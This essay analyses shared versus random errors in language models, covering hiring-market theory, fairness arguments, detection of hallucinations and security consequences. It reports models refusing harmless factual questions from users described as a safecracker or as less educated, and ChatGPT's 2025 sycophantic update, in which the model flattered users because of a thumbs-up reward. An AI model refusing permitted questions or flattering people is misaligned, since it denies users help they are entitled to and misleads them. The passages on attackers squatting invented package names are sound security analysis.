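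Suppose values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, noise is spread evenly from −0.5 to 0.5, and half the applicants can get jobs. Under monoculture the cutoff is 0.5, so someone with a value of 0.75, better than three quarters of the applicants, has a 25% chance of not getting a job. Someone with a value of 0.25 has a 25% chance of getting one. With 25 firms judging independently, an applicant's highest noise term is above 0.38 about 96% of the time and can't exceed 0.5, so noise adds almost the same amount to nearly everyone's best score. The person at 0.75 is then practically certain to get a job, and the person at 0.25 has no chance.

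Peng and Garg proved that when firms judge applicants with different models (polyculture), they come closer to hiring only the best applicants as the number of firms grows. This happens even though the firms share no information and each may judge people badly. When all firms use the same model (monoculture), accuracy stays the same as the number of firms grows.

The proof requires very large errors to be rare enough, as they are with normal or evenly spread noise. If they are more common, an applicant's best score mostly reflects how much one firm overrated them, which can happen to anyone. In a follow-up paper, Peng and Garg showed that with such long-tailed noise, hiring under polyculture becomes random with respect to applicants' value. Adding firms then makes the outcome worse, because each one is another chance for a large overestimate.

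Peng and Garg also simulated job markets in which models trained on Texas census data predicted who had a high income, as a stand-in for who would be a good worker. Five firms with 1,000 jobs each used either one shared model or five different ones. In 47 of 50 comparisons, the firms hired better workers when they used different models than when they all shared even the best of the five. With California data, this happened in only 19 of 50 comparisons, although using different models beat the average result of sharing one in 44. Peng and Garg suggest that the errors in the California data may not meet the theorem's condition.

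Successful applicants do better under monoculture. Anyone whose shared score is above the cutoff gets an offer from every firm and can take their favourite. Under polyculture, an applicant may get an offer only from a firm they like less. Since the same number of people find jobs either way, applicants as a group end up at firms they like more under monoculture. But monoculture is riskier for strong applicants, because one unlucky score can get them rejected by every firm. They would probably have found a job somewhere if firms had judged them separately.

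Monoculture also removes the advantage of sending many applications, because each one gets the same score. Under polyculture, each new application gets a new, independent score. Among US students who used the Common App, a shared college application service, those who applied to 15 or more colleges were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school. A shared score would stop such students from gaining extra chances by applying more often, but it would also mean that persistence doesn't help an individual with a low score. Bana advises job seekers to apply widely, across roles and industries, because more applications through the same vendor won't produce new evaluations.

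### How large can the loss get?

Both theories assume that separate judgements have independent errors. Hedden and Raghavan object that neither people's errors nor models' errors are independent, since managers share prejudices about looks and accents, and models learn from overlapping data. Rival language models' errors do overlap, which supports the objection. The more the errors overlap, the less a firm's own ranking adds, and the smaller the advantage of polyculture.

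Firms can also go back to their own methods if the shared one serves them badly. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved a limit on the loss when each firm chooses its own source of advice. If no firm could do better by changing only its own source, the total value of the people hired is at least half what the best combination of sources would give. This holds for any number of firms and any mix of shared and private rankings. (Robert Kleinberg co-wrote this paper, and Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the earlier one with Raghavan.)

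The proof compares the firms' actual choices with that best combination. When each firm's turn comes under the actual choices, the person it would have hired under the best combination either has already been hired by an earlier firm or is still available. If the people already hired account for at least half the value of the best outcome, the actual outcome is worth at least half as much because it includes them. Otherwise, more than half the value lies in people who were still available. Each firm could have switched to the source it uses in the best combination and, on average, hired someone at least as good as the person still available to it. No firm gains by switching, so the firms must already be getting at least half the value of the best outcome.

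The guarantee requires that no candidate has a negative value, which excludes the cases in which Kleinberg and Raghavan's firms lose money. It also requires rankings that are more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos show that the loss can be unlimited without this second condition, which a systematic bias against good candidates could violate.

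Some extreme cases come very close to losing half the value, so the bound can't be improved, though Hedden and Raghavan expect the usual loss to be much smaller. The bound is also relative to the sources available to firms. If one vendor drove all the others out of business and firms stopped making their own assessments, that vendor's ranking would be the best available combination. Firms that used it would show no loss, even though they could have made better hires with the sources that no longer existed. The bound also covers only the value of the people hired, not the harm to an applicant of being turned down everywhere.

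A monoculture can do better than separate models if its shared model combines their estimates. Hedden and Raghavan simulated firms hiring from a pool of 1,000 candidates. The candidates' true values had a standard deviation of 1, and the errors in the firms' estimates had a standard deviation of 0.5. They compared firms that shared one estimate, firms that each used their own, and firms that shared the average of everyone's estimates. The shared average, an example of an ensemble, led to the best hires for every number of firms they tried. Separate estimates were a close second, and the single shared estimate was further behind.

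Averaging improves accuracy because independent errors partly cancel. With 25 firms, the error in the average has a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{25}$, or 0.1. Under polyculture, the same 25 estimates exist, but each firm uses only its own.

Hedden and Raghavan doubt that anyone would build such an ensemble. One firm might give applicants a personality test while another looks at their social media, and a central vendor would have to pay for both even if the second added little to the first. For averaging to help, the estimates must also contain separate information. Averaging the 495 pymetrics models would not correct for an applicant who played badly one afternoon, because they would all score the same games.

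## Is it fairer for everyone to get the same mistake or for mistakes to fall by lot?

Suppose two neighbours, Ana and Ben, ask a model the same question. Under one policy, a coin toss decides whether both get a wrong answer or neither does. Under another, exactly one of them gets a wrong answer, and the coin decides which. Both policies produce one wrong answer on average and give each neighbour a 50% chance of getting it. The first always leaves Ana and Ben equally well off, but both may get a wrong answer. The second rules that out, but always leaves one of them worse off than the other.

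Fairness can be judged ex ante, by people's chances before the draw, or ex post, by what happens to them after it. The two policies treat Ana and Ben equally well ex ante and differ only ex post.

Greedy decoding resembles the first policy, as long as nobody knows which questions the model gets wrong. In effect, the coin landed during training and the neighbours haven't seen the result. Hedden and Raghavan call this kind of chance epistemic, because it comes from people's ignorance rather than a real draw. Sampling resembles the second policy when many people ask. If two users get independent draws, both can be wrong, but among a million users the share who get a wrong answer hardly varies. The comparison favours sampling, which usually produces more wrong answers in total than greedy decoding.

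### Equal chances, equal results and catastrophes

In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond criticised a theory by John Harsanyi that ranks policies by the sum of people's expected welfare. Under a third policy, Ben always gets the wrong answer and Ana never does. The sum is the same as when a coin decides which of them gets it, so Harsanyi's theory rates the two policies equally. Diamond thought the coin was better because it gives Ben a fair chance. Karni (1996), in *Social welfare functions and fairness*, showed that a theory like Harsanyi's can meet this criticism if it counts the fairness of the procedure as part of the outcome.

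Diamond's argument rules out always picking Ben, but it gives no reason to prefer either of the first two policies, because both give the neighbours equal chances.

Ralph Keeney, who studied public risks, showed in 1980 that a wish for equal chances can conflict with a wish to avoid catastrophes. Suppose Ana's and Ben's risks are independent, with probabilities $p+d$ and $p-d$, and that the value of an outcome, $u$, depends only on how many people are harmed. Both are harmed with probability $p^2-d^2$, and the expected value is

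$$\text{constant} + (p^2-d^2)\,\big[u(0)+u(2)-2u(1)\big]$$

Making the risks more equal means making $d$ smaller, which raises $p^2-d^2$. This is an improvement only if the bracket is positive, meaning that a coin toss between no victims and two is better than one certain victim. Someone who wants to avoid catastrophes believes the opposite. The conflict disappears if the risks aren't independent, because tossing a coin to pick exactly one victim gives both people the same chance of harm and never harms both. But if we consider only the number of victims, we can't explain why tossing that coin is better than always picking Ben.

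Marc Fleurbaey proposed a rule in 2010 that scores a policy by its possible final results. Each result is given the level of welfare that would be just as good if everyone had it, and the policy's score is the average of these levels. Suppose a right answer leaves a person with a welfare of 9 and a wrong one with 1. When one neighbour has 9 and the other has 1, their average is 5, but someone who dislikes inequality would accept a lower equal level. One formula, the square of the average of the square roots, gives 4. A policy with an equal chance of both neighbours being right or both being wrong therefore scores $(9+1)/2 = 5$. Flipping a coin to choose which neighbour gets the wrong answer scores 4, and so does always choosing Ben, because one neighbour always ends up with 9 and the other with 1.

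| Principle | Both or neither | One, picked by coin | Always Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances (Diamond) | Good | Good | Bad |
| Avoiding catastrophe | Bad | Good | Good |
| Equal results (Fleurbaey) | Good | Bad | Bad |

The choice between shared and scattered mistakes therefore depends on whether unequal results are worse than a joint failure. For advice about food, equal results seem a weak reason to prefer the shared mistake. If Ben gets food poisoning, it doesn't help him that Ana has it too. Avoiding catastrophe is a reason to prefer scattered mistakes only if two people falling ill is more than twice as bad as one.

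### Treating like cases alike

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein argued in their 2021 book *Noise* that unexplained variation between judgements is unjust. If two people commit the same crime in the same circumstances, their sentences shouldn't depend on which judge they get or on that judge's mood. Errors in opposite directions don't cancel out, because a sentence that is too lenient for one person doesn't make up for one that is too harsh for another. Neighbours who get opposite advice about the same rice could also complain that the difference is unjust.

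But the complaint is weaker against a sampled model than against a court. Much of the variation between judges is lasting, since some are harsher overall and others are harsher on particular crimes. When one model answers everybody by sampling, people who send it the same text face the same probabilities. Their answers can still differ because sampling is random, much as one judge's sentences can vary with mood.

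"Treat like cases alike" can also mean either giving people the same chances, which sampling does, or giving them the same result, which requires a fixed answer. A fixed wrong answer satisfies the second meaning as well as a right one. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman point out that if a hiring or lending tool wrongly rejects one applicant, treating like cases alike means wrongly rejecting everyone who resembles that applicant. The principle gives a reason to object when one neighbour gets worse advice than the other, but it doesn't show that misleading both would be better.

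### Lotteries for scarce goods

The best-developed case for chance concerns goods too scarce for everyone who should have them. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, start from the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness. In this theory, a person has a claim to a good if there is a reason of fairness, such as need or merit, why that person in particular should get it. Suppose two patients have equal claims to one kidney. Giving it directly to one overrides the other's claim, while a lottery at least gives both a chance, which Broome called a "surrogate satisfaction" of the claim.

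Broome extended this to unequal claims. If equal claims call for equal chances, he thought it implausible that someone with a slightly weaker claim should have no chance at all. He therefore favoured lotteries in which stronger claims get proportionally better chances. If $c_i$ is the strength of person $i$'s claim, the chance of being drawn is

$$w_i = \frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}$$

If three applicants have claims of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 to a single interview, a lottery weighted by those claims gives them chances of 45%, 40% and 15%. If ten employers each interviewed one of the three and always chose the strongest, the other two would never get an interview. With ten separate lotteries, the second applicant would have a 99.4% chance of at least one interview, and the third would have an 80% chance. But the average claim of the person interviewed would fall from 0.9 to 0.77.

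Jain and colleagues add that nobody knows exactly how strong people's claims are. A ranking that always picks the top scorer treats small differences in predicted merit as if they were certain. In one census data set that researchers often use to test such predictions, 95% of people have recorded features that match both someone with a high income and someone with a low one. When a model can't tell people apart, always choosing the same ones leads every employer to make the same errors. Vredenburgh (2025) also uses Broome's account in *Fairness and randomness in decision-making*, arguing that lotteries can be fairer than fixed cutoffs and should not be limited to breaking ties.

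Creel and Hellman defend randomness without relying on Broome. They argue that a single arbitrary decision usually wrongs nobody. A bank that turns down good borrowers for a silly reason loses money, but it has no duty to borrowers to be good at making money. It wrongs them only if it also does something else wrong, such as discriminating by race or breaking a promise. But when the same rule governs most of a market, it shuts people out of jobs or credit altogether. A harm that large needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule lacks. Even a rule that serves each company's interests may not be justified.

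Their remedy is to break up the pattern of rejections, because finding every arbitrary feature in a model is very hard. Several models are often about equally accurate but make mistakes about different people. Suppose one model wrongly rejects only Alice and another wrongly rejects only Juan. If ten employers all used the first model, every one of them would reject Alice. If each employer instead tossed a coin to choose between the two models, the chance that all ten would reject her would be about 0.1%. This works only if the models disagree about her. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, warn that biases in society can lead all the equally good models to rate some qualified people as risky, in which case choosing among the models at random doesn't help those people.

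Hedden and Raghavan doubt that fairness requires giving people with weaker claims a chance. Job applicants differ in merit, and Broome gave no argument for giving people chances in proportion to their claims, except that he found the alternative implausible. Perhaps fairness requires giving the job to the person with the strongest claim. The same person wouldn't necessarily win every time, because claims can also come from need, and getting a good usually reduces a person's need for it.

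They also argue that even if Broome's theory were true, it wouldn't support using many models instead of one. Suppose two applicants should have chances of 90% and 10%. A single fixed ranking that gives them 100% and 0% is off by 10 percentage points for each applicant, while a mix of models that gives them both 50% is off by 40. Intermediate chances aren't fairer just because they are intermediate. This is a good objection to relying on a mix of models to produce fair chances by accident, but it doesn't affect the lottery that Jain, Creel and Wilson propose, which would set the chances at 90% and 10% on purpose.

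Hedden and Raghavan also question whether applicants rejected by a fixed algorithm really had no chance. A sports team that misses the playoffs still had a chance of winning the title when the season began. Applicants may likewise have had a chance while preparing their applications, before the software scored them.

### Why an answer is not like a kidney

Everyone who asks about overnight rice can get the right answer. Nobody gains when someone else gets a wrong one, except where people compete, as drivers choosing a road do. If a provider knew that the answer was "no", it would be absurd to use a lottery to tell only some people the truth. Randomness can make sense only because the provider doesn't know which answer is right.

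When a calibrated model gives one answer a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3, each person has a 70% chance of getting the right answer if everyone gets the more likely one. Sampling an answer separately for each person lowers that chance to 58%. A kidney lottery lowers one patient's chance in order to raise another's, but this lottery raises no one's, so everyone asking would have a reason to reject it before the draw.

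Hedden and Raghavan discuss film awards as a case without scarcity. Every jury can honour the same actor, so if the juries all used the same ranking, more actors would go without an award. They add that if one actor was the best, perhaps that actor should win every award. Factual questions usually have a best answer, which is a reason to give everyone that answer.

A random draw over answers therefore needs a defence other than Broome's. One possible defence is that it prevents everyone from being wrong at once. The loss of accuracy is small when two answers are almost equally likely. If their probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, sampling lowers each person's chance of a right answer from 55% to 50.5%, which someone who particularly feared a universal mistake might accept. The defence is much less attractive at 0.9 and 0.1, where each person's chance falls from 90% to 82% to prevent a universal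 mistake that was already unlikely.

Another defence applies when people need different answers to the same question. Suppose they ask which tax form to use but don't say where they live. Form A is right for 70% of them and form B for the other 30%. If the model always says "form A", it gives the same 30% the wrong answer every time. If it instead picks form A at random 70% of the time and form B 30% of the time, people who need form B get the right answer 30% of the time, but people who need form A now get it only 70% of the time instead of always. One group now gains at the other's expense, as with the kidney, and a lottery weighted by group size begins to look like Broome's.

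This scarcity is usually avoidable, though, because an answer can name both forms and explain who needs which, or the model can ask where the person lives. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models ask for missing details. Five open-weight models received 142 factual questions, once in full and once without a key detail. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for the missing detail or declined to answer in 33.7% of cases. When they did answer, their error rate was 52.0%, up from 39.1% on the full questions. Only 5.7% of the answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing detail or an assumption about it. Drawing answers at random would have spread these errors among users, but asking a follow-up question could have prevented many of them.

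### When the odds depend on who asks

A lottery is fair only if people with equal claims have equal chances. If people who write in a certain dialect get wrong answers more often, a random draw at the last step doesn't make the result fair. *StabilityBench* (2026) distinguishes variation that depends on what users do, such as how they order a prompt, from variation that depends on who they are. The two overlap because people's education and first language affect how they write.

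Unequal odds are easy to miss when answers are also random. Suppose half the people who ask a question write fluent English and get a wrong answer 20% of the time, while the other half write less fluently and get one 40% of the time. If each error is scored as 1, the variance splits into a part due to chance within the groups and a part due to the difference between them:

$$0.21 = 0.20 + 0.01$$

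Chance accounts for about 95% of the variation, yet one group gets twice as many wrong answers as the other. Finding in an audit that the errors were mostly random would not show that they were fairly distributed.

Greedy decoding can remove such a gap or make it total, as with the two wordings of the rice question. In this example, the right answer is more likely for both groups, so everybody would get it. But if the probability of a wrong answer were 0.45 for one group and 0.55 for the other, nobody in the first group would get the wrong answer and everybody in the second would. So when small differences in wording differ between social groups, always giving the most likely answer can produce the most unequal result.

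Several studies have measured how much answers vary with the person asking. To separate this variation from chance, *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) collected ten answers per question in each language at temperature 1. A grading model consistently rated answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew below those in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. The researchers also translated some answers between English and Hindi, and concluded that the grader wasn't simply marking answers down for their language.

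Fluency matters within English too. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, had a model translate real Chinese requests for help with writing into English at different levels of skill, then gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open-weight models. The answers mostly didn't copy spelling and grammar mistakes, but requests that were less well organised or had a poorer vocabulary tended to get answers with the same weaknesses. Each extra point for an aspect of the request, on a four-point scale, went with an answer rated 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale. By comparison, a model ten times as large scored about 0.21 points higher. A model graded the answers, and its scores agreed only moderately with those of two people (a correlation of 0.55).

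*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) reports that models are less accurate on average when questions are not in standard English. Among questions that a model got right in standard English, accuracy fell by 5 to 16 percentage points on one test and 7 to 20 on another when the questions were put into African American or Singaporean English. These ranges probably overstate the effect, because some of the original correct answers were lucky guesses, so almost any rewording would appear to lower the score. The models named in the results are also small or old.

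A user's description of themselves can change the answer they get to the same question. In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) put such descriptions before factual questions. Some descriptions fitted the topic and others did not, such as an aspiring shipbroker asking about medicine. The table shows the percentage of biomedical research questions that each of three models answered correctly.

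| Model | No description | Description fits the topic | Unrelated description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 40.2 | 47.6 | 18.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.2 | 55.0 | 44.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.1 | 47.8 | 41.8 |

Many of the failures were refusals. In one case, a user described as a safecracker asked which country's parliament is called the Vouli. The model replied that it couldn't help with illegal activities, although it had answered "Greece" when given no description of the user. The more advanced models varied less, and on simple trivia most models hardly varied at all.

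*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and a small Llama 3 model, all of which are now old. All three answered questions about common misconceptions less accurately when a short biography presented the user as less educated. Claude 3 Opus refused almost 11% of questions from users presented as less educated and foreign, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. The researchers wrote most of the biographies with a language model and acknowledge that these may be caricatures, so the gaps could be smaller for real users. Still, an assistant's memory may add similar details to real users' prompts.

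Some of these differences aren't errors. Sadi and colleagues found that answers to medical questions were about 45% longer when users said they were a patient, a physician or a researcher, and a longer explanation may suit some of them. But the capital of a country doesn't depend on who asks, and for factual questions a provider can reduce the influence of personal details without making every answer identical. Akpinar and colleagues did this by telling the model it was an objective question-answering assistant. On one set of short factual questions, unrelated descriptions of the user changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy by 22% of its original level without the instruction and by 0.3% with it. For the older Claude 3 Sonnet, the change fell only from 89% to 58%.

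## Are repeated or random mistakes easier to notice, repair and exploit?

Someone who asks a factual question twice and gets two different answers knows that at least one of them is wrong. If the model makes the same mistake every time, asking again doesn't reveal it. The most common methods for detecting errors automatically rely on disagreement between answers, so they work much better on random mistakes than on repeated ones.

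### Measuring disagreement

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed the best-known of these methods in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. It is designed to detect answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning they depend on something irrelevant such as the random seed. For example, when the researchers asked a model what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, it sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a similar but wrong one.

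The method has three steps. The software draws several answers to the same question, usually ten. It then puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" count as one answer. Finally, it computes the entropy of the groups, which is called the semantic entropy:

$$SE = -\sum_c P(c)\,\log_2 P(c)$$

$P(c)$ is the probability of group $c$. If the model's probabilities aren't available, the share of draws that fall in the group works about as well.

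Suppose ten answers about the overnight rice are all worded differently, but seven mean "safe" and three mean "unsafe". The semantic entropy is 0.88 bits, whereas counting every text as a separate answer would give $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits.

The table applies this to the three kitchen questions and adds a fourth, whether it is safe to thaw frozen meat on the counter. The right answer is no, but suppose the model says "yes" 99% of the time.

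| Question | Typical result of ten draws | Semantic entropy (bits) | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk | 9 right, 1 wrong | 0.47 | Right |
| Chicken | 6 right, 4 wrong | 0.97 | Right |
| Rice | 3 right, 7 wrong | 0.88 | Wrong |
| Frozen meat | 10 wrong | 0 | Wrong |

A warning set at 0.8 bits of entropy would alert people who ask about the rice or the chicken, even though the most common answer about chicken is right. Entropy measures how much the answers disagree, not which one is correct. People who ask about frozen meat would get no warning, although nearly all of them get a wrong answer.

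Farquhar and colleagues scored semantic entropy by the chance that it rates a random wrong answer as more uncertain than a random right one, so guessing would score 0.5. Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, semantic entropy scored 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping answers by meaning. They warned that semantic entropy doesn't help when a model is systematically wrong, for instance because it learned a common misconception.

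### Errors that disagreement misses

Tan and colleagues later measured this limitation by testing semantic entropy on four small models. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied between draws, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on errors that repeated every time. It can do worse than guessing on repeated errors because their entropy is close to zero by definition, while some right answers vary and so have higher entropy.

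On mixed sets of questions, the score depends on how many errors of each kind there are. Semantic entropy alone scored 0.595 on the test set in *BEACON* (2026), and combining it with 30 other signals raised the score to 0.825. *HACK* (2025) examined errors that models made despite having the necessary knowledge. Between 9% and 43% of these errors came with high certainty, depending on the model and the measure of certainty.

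Repeated answers from more capable models can show less disagreement to detect. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), the strongest models gave the same answer all five times on 92–97% of the questions in an official law school admission test. They made few errors, but repeated them in all five samples.

Agreement is still useful evidence on questions a model usually gets right. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) studied AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. Agents were right 82–87% of the time when they took nearly the same steps on every run, and 41–65% of the time when their steps varied a lot. But on the 36 hardest tasks, three of the four models did better when their steps varied. If a model usually fails at a task, consistent behaviour probably means it is failing the same way each time.

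Long answers have a similar problem, because one random mistake can lead to a series of consistent ones. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compared the first invented claim in an answer with the invented claims that directly followed it. The later claims were nearly four times as common, but their semantic entropy was about 30% lower. Once a false claim is part of the text, the model can continue from it with less uncertainty.

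### Stable and wrong

*When Stability Fails* (Riasat, March 2026) shows that repeatability is a poor guide to accuracy. Riasat gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, all since replaced by newer versions, a table of statistics about genes in lung cancer samples and asked them to select genes by stated rules. Each model ran ten times per task at temperature zero.

Riasat measured how similar two lists were by dividing the number of genes on both lists by the number on at least one. A score of 1 means the lists are identical, and 0 means they have no genes in common.

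| Comparison | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 genes: one run with another | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Top 20 genes: model with reference list | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Genes within a set range: model with reference list | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.00 |

In the top-20 task, each model repeated its own list every time, but only Gemini's matched the reference list. GPT-5.2's list shared only five genes with the reference, giving it a score of 0.14.

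The top-20 scores are weaker evidence of error than they look, because the models were told to weigh both the size of a gene's effect and its statistical significance, while the reference list was based on significance alone. GPT-5.2 may have followed the instructions and still got a low score. Finding genes within a set range was a fairer test, since it only required reading one column. Judging by its scores on that test, Gemini returned all 35 correct genes along with about 90 others.

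The clearest errors were invented genes. In another ranking task, Claude returned 20 gene names per run that weren't in the table. The invented names recurred from run to run, so repeating the question would not have exposed them, but a simple check against the table would have.

Changing how a question is asked can also expose errors that repeating it does not. When Ding shuffled the options in 48 multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer stayed the same in every order on only 56% of them, so some of its earlier consistency had come from the position of the options. But rewording doesn't expose every error. On 28% of the science questions in the main study, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who asked, although they had all written their own prompts. However, usually only two or three participants asked each question, and some questions were ambiguous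 or had a wrong answer key.

### When agreement confirms nothing

People often treat agreement as confirmation, but it is only as strong as the second source is independent. When a second source agrees, the odds that the first was right change as follows:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\Pr(\text{second agrees} \mid \text{first is right})}{\Pr(\text{second agrees} \mid \text{first is wrong})}$$

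Suppose a model is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, so the odds that an answer is right are 4 to 1. A second source that is equally accurate and makes independent errors agrees with 80% of the model's right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. The fraction is $0.8/0.2 = 4$, so agreement raises the odds to 16 to 1, a 94% chance that the answer is right. If the second source is a rival model whose errors overlap like those of the two invented models with 20% error rates, agreement raises the chance to 91%. A copy of the first model with greedy decoding agrees whether the answer is right or wrong, so the fraction is 1 and the chance stays at 80%.

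Sampling makes copies somewhat more informative, but only up to a point. With the correlation of 0.25 from the kitchen questions, the formula given earlier for forecasts with correlated errors implies that a million users' answers are only about as informative as four independent ones.

The Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* (2026) applies this argument to companies that have several AI agents check one another's work. If all the agents share a blind spot, they agree confidently, so a failed check looks the same as a successful one.

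The same thing can happen when people consult a model and then compare answers. In *The Alien Mean*, Kowal describes a strategist, an analyst who checks the strategist's work and a consultant who approves it, all of whom have asked a model. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who opened the chat followed its wrong advice about 80% of the time. If two colleagues received the same wrong advice and each independently followed it at that rate, both would repeat the mistake about 64% of the time, and each might take the other's answer as confirmation. Kowal suggests that people write down their own answer before they ask a model.

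### Reproducing and repairing a mistake

Repeated mistakes are easier to repair because engineers can reproduce them. If a user reports a wrong answer from a model that uses greedy decoding, an engineer can usually get the same answer by asking the question once. After changing the model, the engineer can ask again to check that the mistake is gone.

A rare random mistake takes far more testing to find than a repeated one. If a model gives a wrong answer with probability $e$, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ tries is $1-(1-e)^n$. For a 95% chance, $n$ has to be about $3/e$. A mistake that happens once in 1,000 answers therefore takes about 3,000 tries to find, and another 3,000 tries without an error to be reasonably sure that a repair has made it rarer than that. An engineer who tried only ten times would have a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong, but if a million people asked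 the question, about 1,000 would get the wrong answer.

The provider can avoid some of this work if it has recorded the random seed and can repeat the calculation exactly. An engineer can then replay the answer a user complained about, but this doesn't show how often other users get that answer.

### One update, 500 million users

In April 2025, a ChatGPT update showed how quickly a shared fault can spread and be removed. The update made GPT-4o, then the main ChatGPT model, more sycophantic. The model flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

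According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday, it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI responded in two steps, neither of which required users to do anything. That night it changed the hidden instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, and on Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

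OpenAI thinks several training changes, each of which had looked useful alone, may have combined to cause the problem. It believes that together they weakened the model's main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. One change rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, which probably added to the problem because people can prefer agreeable answers.

The fault was easy to repair but had been hard to notice before release. The results of OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. Users may rarely complain about a fault that pleases them, however often it repeats.

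### A habit visible only in the totals

A stranger case took months to resolve. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) explains why OpenAI's models began mentioning goblins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often. A single goblin in an answer looked harmless, so the change was clear only in counts over many conversations.

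OpenAI traced the habit to the training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which one reward tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

The habit also spread to conversations without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had used some of the model's own answers as examples in later training, which could reinforce the habit. The company retired the personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so it had the habit too. For its programming tool Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to avoid mentioning the creatures.

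Returning to an earlier version removed the sycophantic update completely, but a habit that had already entered the next model's training data had no such quick repair. Mentions of goblins were also unusually easy to count, because the company could search for the word. Random mistakes about food safety share no such word, so counting them would require checking whether the answers are true.

### Invented software packages

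Attackers can prepare for mistakes they can predict. For example, language models sometimes recommend packages (ready-made code that programmers download from public collections) that don't exist. An attacker who knows which names a model tends to invent can publish harmful code under one of them and wait for programmers to install it.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models and 21.7% of those recommended by open models didn't exist. The models invented more than 205,000 different package names.

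Most of those names would be useless to an attacker if they never came up again. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced invented names and ran each one ten more times. According to the security company Socket, 43% of the invented names came back every time and 39% never did. If every name had a 50% chance of returning on each run, only about 0.1% would have come back all ten times. So some of the names were close to random, while others came back consistently enough for an attacker to rely on.

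Newer models still invent package names. A conference abstract published by OpenSSF (2026) describes a repeat of the study with five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. They invented between 4.62% and 6.10% of the package names they gave. All five invented some of the same names, so switching to a rival model would not always protect a programmer.

There is also evidence that people would install such packages. Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* reports that the researcher Bar Lanyado published a harmless package under a name that models had repeatedly invented, and that it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months. That figure may include automated downloads, so it doesn't show how many people a model had misled.

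Greedy decoding makes models invent package names less often but more predictably. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named under ordinary settings and 19.3% with greedy decoding, but the greedy results were the same on every run. Giving the models relevant information to consult lowered the rate further, to 11.5%.

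An attacker can exploit an invented package name even if only a small share of users get it. If a million programmers ask for code and 1% of the answers contain the same invented name, an attacker who has published a package under that name could reach 10,000 people. If those 10,000 answers each contained a different name, publishing a package under one of them would reach only one person. Repetition also helps defenders, who can run common prompts themselves and block or reserve the names that keep appearing.

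### Passwords that only look random

A predictable password is a mistake in itself. *Vibe Password Generation*, a study by the security company Irregular, asked several models for a password in many separate conversations. In 50 conversations, Claude Opus 4.6 produced only 30 different passwords, and one came up 18 times. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash didn't repeat any one password as often, but their passwords also followed clear patterns.

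Each additional bit of entropy doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs. A truly random password of the same length would have had about 98 bits, but Irregular estimated only 27 for Claude's. Even that estimate makes the passwords look safer than they are, because it is an average. An attacker who guessed the most common password would have been right on the first try in 36% of the conversations.

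Claude's passwords remained easy to guess even when the temperature was raised. At temperature zero, it gave the same password in all ten tries. At 1.0, the highest setting available for that model, that password came up in two of ten tries.

Programming agents sometimes invent passwords while setting up software, so users may not know that a model chose theirs. Agents can avoid predictable passwords by running an ordinary password generator, as some already do. OECD's *AI-Generated Passwords Found Predictable and Insecure, Experts Warn* (2026) records advice to replace AI-generated passwords already in use.

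### The two patterns compared

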